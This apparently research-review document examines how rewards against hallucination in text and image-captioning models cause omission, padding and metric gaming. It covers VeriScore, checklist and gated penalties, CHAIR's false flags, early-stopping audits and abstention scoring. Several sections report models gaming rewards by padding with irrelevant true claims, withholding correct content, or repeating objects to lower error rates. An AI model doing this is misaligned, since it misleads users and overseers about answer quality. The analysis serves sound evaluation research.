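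Amatya and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a model without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0, so the reward strongly favours writing about something else when the model has no information about a subject.

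Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Supported claims rose to 38.3 and precision to 74.5%, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that correct but less relevant general statements had inflated both numbers. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but it dropped below 50% again when they gave more weight to detail.

The number of supported claims is a poor measure of coverage. The fine-tuned model made the fewest supported claims and still won 51% of its comparisons, while the model with precision and detail terms made more than twice as many and lost most of its comparisons. Measuring coverage also requires checking whether the claims are relevant.

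### Attempts to repeat the Meta result

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the Meta study with far less computing power. They ran 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general questions. They present these results as showing the limits of using a tenth of the training, not as a refutation of the Meta study.

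The fall in detail probably came from supervised fine-tuning. In a second run with the full reward, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 in the original model to 10.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.1 after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning may have been too short to add facts back.

About 36% of the biographies from this second run contained claims that were true but irrelevant. The share was similar or higher, up to about 46%, for the other methods that produced long answers. Models seem to pad biographies of obscure people even without this reward, and a reward that ignores relevance gives them credit for it.

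The same comparison included FAITH, a method that trains models on short factual questions. After training, the model's biographies averaged three words, down from 274. The short example answers seem to have caused this drop more than any penalty for errors did. But the model also had the highest precision of any method, so a developer who looked only at precision would have chosen it.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. They measured F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to an expected number. The reward raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 and that of Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, but the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B fell slightly. The Meta result may therefore depend quite heavily on the model being trained.

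### Rewarding the facts an answer should contain

Li and colleagues at Baidu measured coverage more directly. They had the original model answer each training question eight times, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items, leaving a checklist of correct facts that the model could state. The reward for recall was the share of the checklist that an answer covered, and a related term penalised answers that contradicted the checklist.

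A small model estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the average of these estimates served as a separate truthfulness reward. Unlike Meta's reward, it had no extra 1 in the denominator, so an answer with one safe claim could score as well as an answer with fifty. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the two kinds of reward. The table shows results on two question sets, LongWiki and LongFact. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target, and the win rate is against the original model.

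| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% | |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| Both, in equal parts | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone cut recall on LongWiki almost in half. This is good evidence of omission blindness, because only the reward weights changed between versions, not the model or the training method. Every version had the same penalty for excessive length, so that penalty can't explain why one lost so much more recall than another. On LongFact, however, recall rose slightly under the truthfulness reward, even though the judge usually preferred the original model's answers.

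Adding the checklist removed the loss on LongWiki and left precision well above its starting point, though 17 points lower than with truthfulness alone.

Li and colleagues also tested a cruder remedy, a bonus for the number of claims, on a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its LongFact win rate was 29.6% with a FActScore reward alone and 70.3% with the bonus added. In the Meta study, a bonus for detail lowered the win rate. The starting models may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' model wrote sparser answers to LongFact questions than Meta's did, and the first facts added to a sparse answer are more likely to be ones the reader wants.

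Li and colleagues kept a claim on the checklist only if the original model had stated it and Wikipedia supported it. The checklist would therefore omit any valid inference that no article supports, and a model could drop such an inference without losing any of the recall reward.

### A penalty that depends on the quality of the answer

The medical-AI company Baichuan encountered both padding and omission while training a model to answer health questions. The model's main reward came from an LLM judge, which checked each item on a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do or avoid. This reward encourages completeness, but Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Baichuan-M3* that it also encourages invention. Once a model satisfies the common criteria, it tries to earn the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which are more likely to be wrong.

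The usual correction subtracts the hallucination rate, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the rubric score. Dou and colleagues name two ways a model can exploit this. It can pad an answer with correct statements of little value ("redundancy-induced dilution"), or it can avoid risk, for example by writing less ("penalty-induced conservatism").

To limit dilution, they changed the penalty to merge claims with the same meaning and weight each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. Merging stops a model from lowering the penalty by restating one fact in several ways. But the penalty is still a rate, so a model can lower it by adding different safe facts. The weighting should concentrate the penalty on an answer's central claims, although similarity to a sentence may not measure clinical importance.

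To limit conservatism, they added a gate, which applies more of the penalty as the rubric score rises. They set its thresholds at 0.75 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Below the first, the penalty has almost no effect, and above the second it applies almost in full. Their formula gives these values:

| Rubric score | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the penalty applied | 0.7% | 7.6% | 50% | 92.4% | 99.3% |

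The model is meant to learn to give good answers before it learns to avoid hallucinations. While its answers are still weak, cutting doubtful content barely increases its reward.

Dou and colleagues compared three versions of the reward, starting each training run from the same partly trained model. They present the results as a graph, so the numbers are approximate. The quality score comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics.

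| Reward | HealthBench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | about 0.68 | rose to about 0.08 |
| Fixed penalty | fell severely (no figure given) | about as low as with the gate |
| Gated penalty | about 0.665 | fell to about 0.035 |

In the finished model, training with the gated penalty cut the share of claims refuted by evidence from 4.68% to 2.45%, but it still lowered the HealthBench score slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

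The comparison shows that a fixed penalty can damage the quality of medical answers. It doesn't show exactly how, because Dou and colleagues report neither the length of the answers nor what disappeared from them. The gated version also merged and weighted claims, so the gate may account for only part of the improvement.

The gate also works less well if the checker flags too many claims. When it flags more than 8% of an answer's weighted claims, the penalty grows faster than the rubric score over some range of scores, so a better answer earns a lower total reward. This is unlikely to matter much at the rates in Baichuan's experiment. But suppose a checker flagged 35% of claims, as the literal judge did in the Augnito study. An answer with a rubric score of 0.80 would then earn about 0.77 in total, and one with a rubric score of 0.90 only about 0.58. Unless it removed the flagged claims,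 a model could lose reward by improving its answers.

### Charging for omissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent put a price on omissions. Its system, which Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *KuaFu*, compresses records of what people click on, read and buy, and a language model then answers questions about each person's interests. In the last stage of training, a judge compared each answer with the original records. An answer earned a bonus for completeness and lost points for each kind of error it contained:

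| Error | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Fabrication, such as a brand that is not in the records | 0.45 |
| A wrong date | 0.24 |
| Faulty reasoning or a distorted fact | 0.24 |
| Saying that something is absent when the records contain it | 0.07 |

A separate, stronger judge scored answers to 1,000 test questions. The share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share without any errors rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.5%. Human raters checked a subset and found almost the same changes, so the judge's biases alone don't explain the improvement.

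The share of answers that wrongly said something was absent rose slightly, by 1.5 points, or 1.3 according to the human raters. This error also carries the smallest penalty. Suppose a model's best guess is that a record mentions a certain brand. It loses 0.45 if it names the brand and is wrong, but only 0.07 if it wrongly says there is no such brand. Leaving aside the completeness bonus, it therefore scores better by denying that the brand is there whenever the chance that naming it would be a fabrication exceeds about 13%. Hui and colleagues say they designed the reward to have this asymmetry.

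These results make KuaFu the best example here of a large fall in fabrication without an obvious loss of content. But Hui and colleagues report no version without the completeness bonus, so the bonus may not be why completeness held up. Their measure of completeness is also coarse. The judge chose between complete, partial and missing, and considered only the parts of the question that the answer addressed. An answer could lose a few useful details and still count as complete.

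### False flags in the checkers

The losses of detail and recall in these experiments are evidence of omission blindness. None of the studies trained one model with a checker that accepts valid inferences and another with a checker that rejects them, so they can't show how much false flags contributed to these losses. However, there is some evidence that the checkers flagged valid claims.

The best evidence comes from an audit by Amatya and colleagues. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged, without seeing its verdicts. They counted a claim as supported if the evidence stated or clearly implied all of it. Where the two agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were 35% of the claims it had rejected.

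In the Meta study, the original Llama model had about 22 claims per answer flagged as unsupported, and the main trained model had about 11. If the audit's error rate applied to these claims, and training removed valid and invalid claims at the same rate, about four of the 11 claims that disappeared from each answer were valid. This estimate is rough, because the audit covered different answers and an equal number of accepted and rejected claims. Amatya and colleagues also don't say how many of the false flags involved inference.

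Factuality scores also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. VeriScore treats a claim without evidence the same as a false one, so a narrower search would have made many true claims look like hallucinations.

*Baichuan-M3* describes a checker with a separate label, "uncertain", for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In the final evaluation, an uncertain claim counts half as much as a refuted one, but in training the two carry the same penalty. This could discourage inferences about a particular patient. Medical guidelines can confirm that ibuprofen causes ulcers, but not that it probably caused this patient's pain. To save time, the checker also reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings,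 and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage. The checker could then give a correct dose the verdict it gave a wrong one.

Tencent instead told its judge to be lenient about "mild inference" and to flag only substantive errors. That may be one reason its model's answers became more accurate without becoming less complete. Repeating the training with a strict judge and the same reward weights and data would show how much the leniency mattered.

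## What released image-captioning models leave out

Omissions are easier to count in descriptions of photographs than in biographies or medical notes, because people have already listed what many photographs contain. COCO, a large public collection of photographs of everyday scenes, has labels for 80 kinds of object, such as people, chairs and dogs. A researcher can download a trained model, ask it to describe COCO images, and count the objects it invents and the ones it omits.

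### How CHAIR counts objects

The standard metric for invented objects is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to COCO's categories ("player" becomes "person") and checks them against a list for that image. The list combines COCO's labels with the objects that five people named when they captioned the same image. There are two scores:

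CHAIRi = mentions of objects that are not in the image ÷ all mentions of objects

CHAIRs = captions with at least one such mention ÷ all captions

Neither score counts the objects a caption misses. This made sense in 2018, when a caption was a one-sentence summary that nobody expected to be complete. Models now write whole paragraphs about an image, and readers can reasonably expect these to be more complete.

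CHAIRi is one minus precision, so leaving out any object that is more likely than average to be hallucinated lowers it. The riskiest objects tend to come late in a caption. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, divided the captions of four models into thirds and found that the models invented 3–8% of the objects in the first third and 21–41% of those in the last. A caption that ends sooner will therefore usually have a lower CHAIRi. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, measured a CHAIRi of 2.4% when they asked InstructBLIP for a short caption and 27.0% when they asked for a detailed description. *OVFact* (2025) points out that a model can also improve its score by naming no objects at all.

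### Objects that CHAIR flags wrongly

CHAIR matches words without regard to context, so it produces false flags. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a caption describes an empty park as looking like a great place for people to spend a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination, although the caption doesn't describe anyone as being there. Wang and Lai identify three other common mistakes: CHAIR treats the colour orange as the fruit, "seated" and "tied" as a seat and a tie, and "no dog" as a mention of a dog that is present.

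These mistakes made up 9 of the 431 hallucinations that CHAIR counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, and 127 of the 440 (29%) it counted for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. After Wang and Lai filtered out most of the newer model's real hallucinations, 123 of the remaining 137 flags were false. Optimising that model further against CHAIR would mostly train it to avoid certain words.

Incomplete labels can cause false flags too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that COCO's original labels miss 13.1% of the objects in a sample of 600 images. The false-flag rate should be well below that, because CHAIR needs only one label per kind of object and also accepts anything the human captions mention. COCO's labels also include some objects that aren't there, so a model sometimes gets credit for naming them. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked COCO images used in a yes-or-no test and found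 more mistakes among objects marked present than among those marked absent.

CHAIR covers only the objects in its 80-category vocabulary. Lamps, for example, are not on the list, so mentioning one does not change a model's score, whether the lamp is real or invented.

### Four models trained to hallucinate less

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) audited four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained with direct preference optimisation or a similar method. The source of the preferences differed between versions. RLAIF-V learned from the feedback of open-source AI models, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, and CSR from its own ratings, corrected by a measure of how well text matches an image. HA-DPO learned to reject answers into which its developers had inserted hallucinations.

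Lee had every model describe the same 500 COCO images in detail. Recall is the share of object types in an image that the caption names.

| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | Words per caption | Kinds of object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
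| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four versions invented fewer objects but also named fewer real ones. None was clearly better than the original on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a second set of 500 images, CSR was slightly worse.

Some of the content lost in the second set was correct. Lee looked at the kinds of object that the original model named and a trained model left out. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, 38.5% to 41.8% of these were in the image, compared with 73.1% of all the kinds of object that the original model named. The trained models therefore dropped errors at a higher rate than correct objects.

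### Stopping the original model early

To find out how much of the improvement required training, Lee made the original model write shorter captions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, including one that ends the text. Lee added a constant to the score of the ending token, so the model stopped sooner. Each shortened caption was the beginning of the full one.

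Lee then chose the constant that brought the original model's recall down to that of a trained model, and compared their hallucination rates. To avoid tailoring the constant to the test images, Lee chose it on half of the images and made the comparison on the other half. For CHAIR-DPO the calculation goes as follows:

- The full gain from training is 14.39 − 3.90 = 10.49 points.
- When the original model stops early enough to match CHAIR-DPO's recall of about 65%, its CHAIRi is 6.29%.
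- The gain that remains at equal recall is 6.29 − 3.90 = 2.39 points.
- Early stopping therefore reproduces 1 − 2.39/10.49, or 77%, of the full gain.

The results for the three models with large losses of recall were similar on both sets of images.

| Model | Reproduced, first set | Points left, first set | Reproduced, second set | Points left, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 4.26 | 58% | 4.99 |
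| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 2.39 | 61% | 4.61 |
| CSR | 86% | 1.28 | 74% | 2.46 |

HA-DPO's gain was too small to divide up reliably, and Lee found no measurable part of it that survived at equal recall.

Lee repeated the comparison on AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images and a wider range of objects. Early stopping reproduced all of CSR's gain and 64% of CHAIR-DPO's, but only 20% of RLAIF-V's, because RLAIF-V's coverage had fallen by just 1.8 points.

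### Why caption length misses the loss

RLAIF-V's captions named a third fewer kinds of object than the original model's, even though they were slightly longer. When Lee matched the models on word count instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of any model's gain, and none of RLAIF-V's. Controlling only for length would therefore have missed most of the effect.

Lee also tried the reverse, lowering the score of the ending token so that the trained models wrote more. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 words to 117, but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall. At least 94% of the object mentions they added were of kinds the caption had already named. In one case, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake.

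This repetition can improve the score because CHAIRi, as Lee calculates it, counts every mention. If a caption invents a cat, naming a real dog three times instead of once lowers the share of mentions that are invented. When Lee made HA-DPO write enough to match the original model's recall, its CHAIRi was still 1.7 points lower than the original's. But the share of distinct objects that were invented was no lower, and 83% of its object mentions were repeats. Padding can similarly improve rate-based scores for long factual answers.

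### What training added

Part of the gain remained at equal recall, most clearly for RLAIF-V, and another of Lee's tests suggests why. Lee gave each model the original captions and measured how much training had changed the probability of every object word. In RLAIF-V, the typical probability of an invented object fell about a thousandfold, and that of a real object about fifteenfold. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee swapped in an unrelated image, so RLAIF-V was using the picture to tell real objects from invented ones. But training had also made it less likely to name real objects. In the other three models, the differences were small and didn't depend on having the right image.

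RLAIF-V was also more cautious when asked whether an object was present. On one set of such questions, it answered "yes" 33.5% of the time and had an accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 40.6% and 88.4% for the original model. When Lee made the original model say "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V did, its accuracy dropped by almost the same amount.

The original model may be able to do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe the images "briefly", CHAIRi fell to 11.46% while recall stayed at 79.0%. Early stopping gave a CHAIRi of 13.15% at that recall, although the difference on COCO could be due to chance. The gains that remain at equal recall are measured only against early stopping, and a better prompt might account for more of them.

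### Putting the missing objects back

The original model's captions named about half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed on COCO, so Lee tried adding these to the trained models' captions. If the original model named a handbag and the trained model didn't, and the original had given that word a high enough probability, a program appended the sentence "There is also a handbag in the image" without checking it against the photograph. Lee set the probability threshold on the first set of images and tested it on the second. On the second set, the original model had a recall of 80.1%, and 26.9% of the distinct objects it named were wrong.

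| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Wrong objects before | Wrong objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% | 79.2% | 8.4% | 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% | 79.5% | 7.6% | 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% | 79.7% | 12.2% | 25.8% |

Restoration recovered nearly all of the lost recall but reversed most of the improvement in accuracy. More than half of the added objects were wrong. For CHAIR-DPO, training had cut the error rate by 19 points, and restoration raised it by 17.

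A stricter threshold, meant to recover half of the lost recall, worked better. With it, RLAIF-V's recall was 72.3% and 12.1% of its objects were wrong, compared with 17.5% for the original model stopped early at the same recall. Combining the two models can therefore beat stopping the original early, but a developer who wanted to recover all of the lost recall would need some way to check the added objects.

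### Whether training on the metric causes the loss

Lee compared finished models and makes no claim about what caused the changes. The four versions differ in their data and training methods as well as in their source of preferences, and only CHAIR-DPO learned from CHAIR. Early stopping reproduces the trained models' scores, which shows that omission is enough to produce most of the improvement. It doesn't show how the trained models improved, since they kept writing long captions.

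Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train InstructBLIP with two different rewards, 1 − CHAIRi and an F1 score that also counted the real objects a caption included.

| Reward | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| CHAIRi alone | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| F1 score | 6.8% | 70.2% |

Rewarding CHAIRi alone cut recall by more than two thirds, while the F1 reward achieved almost the same hallucination rate and lowered recall by about one point. Each model was trained only once, but the gap in recall is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs. This is some of the clearest evidence that omission blindness causes a model to drop correct content.

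These studies provide much less evidence about valid statements being wrongly flagged as hallucinations. An object in plain view is closer to a stated fact than to an inference, and neither study varied how strictly the checker judged. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples does hint at a problem. The original model described a skier passing "a series of orange flags", which they did not mark as a hallucination, but the model trained with the F1 reward left the flags out. Flags are not among COCO's 80 categories, so omitting them could not lower the recall score. A word-matching checker might also have mistaken "orange" for the fruit and penalised the phrase, though a single caption can't show that it did.

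Lee's audit also covers only one prompt and one base model, from 2023. The loss of coverage also appears in newer models. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied three existing training methods to Qwen3-VL-4B in *SARGO*, the model's coverage on AMBER fell from 74.2% to between 66.6% and 68.8%. However, only one of the three methods caused a clear drop on Gemma3-4B. Nobody has yet compared these newer models at equal recall, and false flags could matter more for them, given how often CHAIR made errors on Qwen3-VL-8B's captions.

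### Rewards that protect coverage

SARGO itself is a training method designed to prevent such losses. Its reward compares each new caption with one that the model wrote for the same image before training. It contains three protections:

- A coverage term rewards the caption for naming more of the labelled objects than the earlier one did, and penalises it for naming fewer.
- A coverage gate reduces the credit for accuracy when coverage falls. If the earlier caption named eight of ten objects and the new one names six, the new caption loses a quarter of that credit.
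- A response-quality gate cuts the whole reward if the caption is repetitive or has less than 35% as many words as the earlier one. At half that minimum length, a caption keeps only 29% of its reward.

The researchers removed each part in turn while training Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the results on AMBER, whose hallucination score is similar to CHAIRi.

| Reward | Hallucination score | Coverage |
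|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| Full reward | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the response-quality gate | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| Without the coverage term | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| Without the coverage gate | 4.1% | 69.8% |
| Without the hallucination term | 5.6% | 77.2% |

Removing the response-quality gate produced the best hallucination score but also the worst captions, which were extremely short. Removing either coverage protection caused captions to omit many correct objects and slightly worsened the hallucination score. On a second test, scored with CHAIR, removing the coverage term lowered CHAIRi from 5.8% to 5.4% and CHAIRs from 34.7% to 30.7%, but recall fell from 75.9% to 68.3%. Protecting coverage therefore added at most a few hallucinations and kept many more correct objects.

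The reward alone was not enough. When the researchers used it with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the hallucination score fell only to 7.2% and coverage dropped to 71.5%. The standard method adjusts every word of a poor caption equally, including the correct ones. SARGO measures how much more probable each word becomes when the model is also given the image's labels and human captions, and it penalises the better-supported words less. But the coverage reward still counts only labelled objects, so it does not reward a model for keeping a sound inference about what is happening in the scene.

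### Changing how captions are written

Other methods intervene as the model writes, without changing its training. Wang and Lai prompt the model to check whether each object is in the image, combine its answer with signals from inside the model, and block the riskiest mentions. A developer chooses what share to block. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images, with the last column calculated from their counts.

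| Mentions blocked | Invented objects left | Real objects lost | Real objects lost per further invention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 | |
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 8.5 |

The first step loses few real objects for each invented one it removes, but the last removes 16 invented objects and loses 136 real ones. *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a method that has two settings. The milder setting lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 16.4% to 9.0% and reduced recall by 4.3 points. The stronger one lowered CHAIRi to 5.5% but reduced recall by another 11.4 points.

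*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) argues that a fair comparison has to keep recall close to its starting level. Its method adjusts the model's internal state only when the model's attention to the image drops below a threshold. With the standard way of choosing words, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi from 13.0% to 10.9%, while recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. Lee got a similar trade-off by asking the same model to be brief, although the two studies set different length limits. The result for Qwen-VL-Chat is more convincing because CHAIRi fell from 12.5% to 11.2% while recall rose from 75.6% to 77.4%, which ending captions early could not have achieved.

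## Factual questions and the choice between answering and abstaining

A model writing a caption can leave out an object it is unsure of and still describe the rest. But when a question has a single answer, such as the year a politician took office, the model must either answer or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". If a scoring rule penalises every error, the model may withhold correct answers that it is unsure of. Guessing scores better than abstaining when the rule counts only correct answers, even if the model has good reason to abstain.

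### Calibration and discrimination

A model that could identify exactly which of its answers were wrong would not need to withhold any correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that current models can't do this, and that researchers have overlooked the problem by focusing on calibration.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide which answers to withhold.

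The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5. The model that always reports 0.6 confidence also scores 0.5.

### The price of a low error rate

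To estimate the effect of weak discrimination, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores that tended to be higher for correct answers but overlapped heavily with those for wrong ones, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The adjusted scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Next they made the simulated model abstain below a confidence cut-off and raised the cut-off until it answered only 5% of all questions wrongly. By then it was withholding 52% of its correct answers.

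The table adds their results for better discrimination. The last two columns follow from the starting accuracy of 75%.

| AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Questions still answered correctly | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 71% | under 24% |

The 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, about 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers, although this estimate depends heavily on the distribution the simulation assumes for the highest scores.

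For every 100 questions, the simulated model gives up 39 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. That helps the user only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

The simulation shows the loss that a given amount of overlap would cause, but not how much overlap real models have. To estimate this, Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One study averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. These results come from older models. Yona and colleagues also conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, but they acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent the truth internally and that researchers need better ways to extract it.

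They also plotted the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models with more reliable answers declined far more often and got fewer questions right overall. No model combined high reliability with high coverage. This pattern fits the conjecture, but the models differ in many other ways, and developers may not have tried hard to achieve both.

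### What abstention costs newer models

An experiment in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measures what individual models lose by abstaining. Four models were given the 4,326 questions of the original SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The error figures below are the accuracies minus the published net scores (correct minus wrong), so they are rounded.

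| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Share of correct answers lost | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% | 33% |

All four models lost correct answers, but the first three lost fewer than the simulation suggests. At an AUROC of 0.71, removing 68% of errors would also remove roughly 38% of correct answers. Agreement between two answers therefore seems a better signal than the simulated one, at least for these models and questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gained less, perhaps because it already abstained on about a third of the questions and had fewer easy errors left to catch.

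*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the Omniscience Index, which scores models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. A model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the index launched in late 2025, and the best score was 13.

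Scores improved quickly, but the most accurate model still rarely abstained. On a 2026 edition of the leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its index score was only 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 6%.

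Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on this benchmark, at 17%, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.5. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so Grok abstained on most of those questions. All these models now have successors.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else create the opposite pressure. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

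The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

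When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick o4-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its correct answers rose by about 6 points and its errors by about 56, so only about one in ten of the answers it had withheld would have been right. Most of its abstentions were therefore justified, and training it with a grade based on accuracy would have removed them.

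### The confidence threshold

A penalty for errors can make abstention worthwhile, by the same reasoning that earlier gave a confidence cut-off for including a claim in a longer text. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering with a probability c of being right has an expected score of c − L(1 − c), which is above zero only when:

c > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average.

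A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym is less serious than a wrong figure for a lift's load limit.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might say that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same threshold as a penalty of 3. An unsure model can then guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are heavily penalised, much as students do in exams. They suggest adding such rubrics to popular benchmarks, since developers give less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

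They tested the idea on the four models in the first results table above. Without a rubric, the agreement check lowered every model's accuracy, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With a rubric, it improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of deciding whether to abstain.

The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but not enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Stating the penalty therefore tests whether a model can adjust its caution, but doesn't give it that ability. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model still has to judge the stakes in ordinary use.

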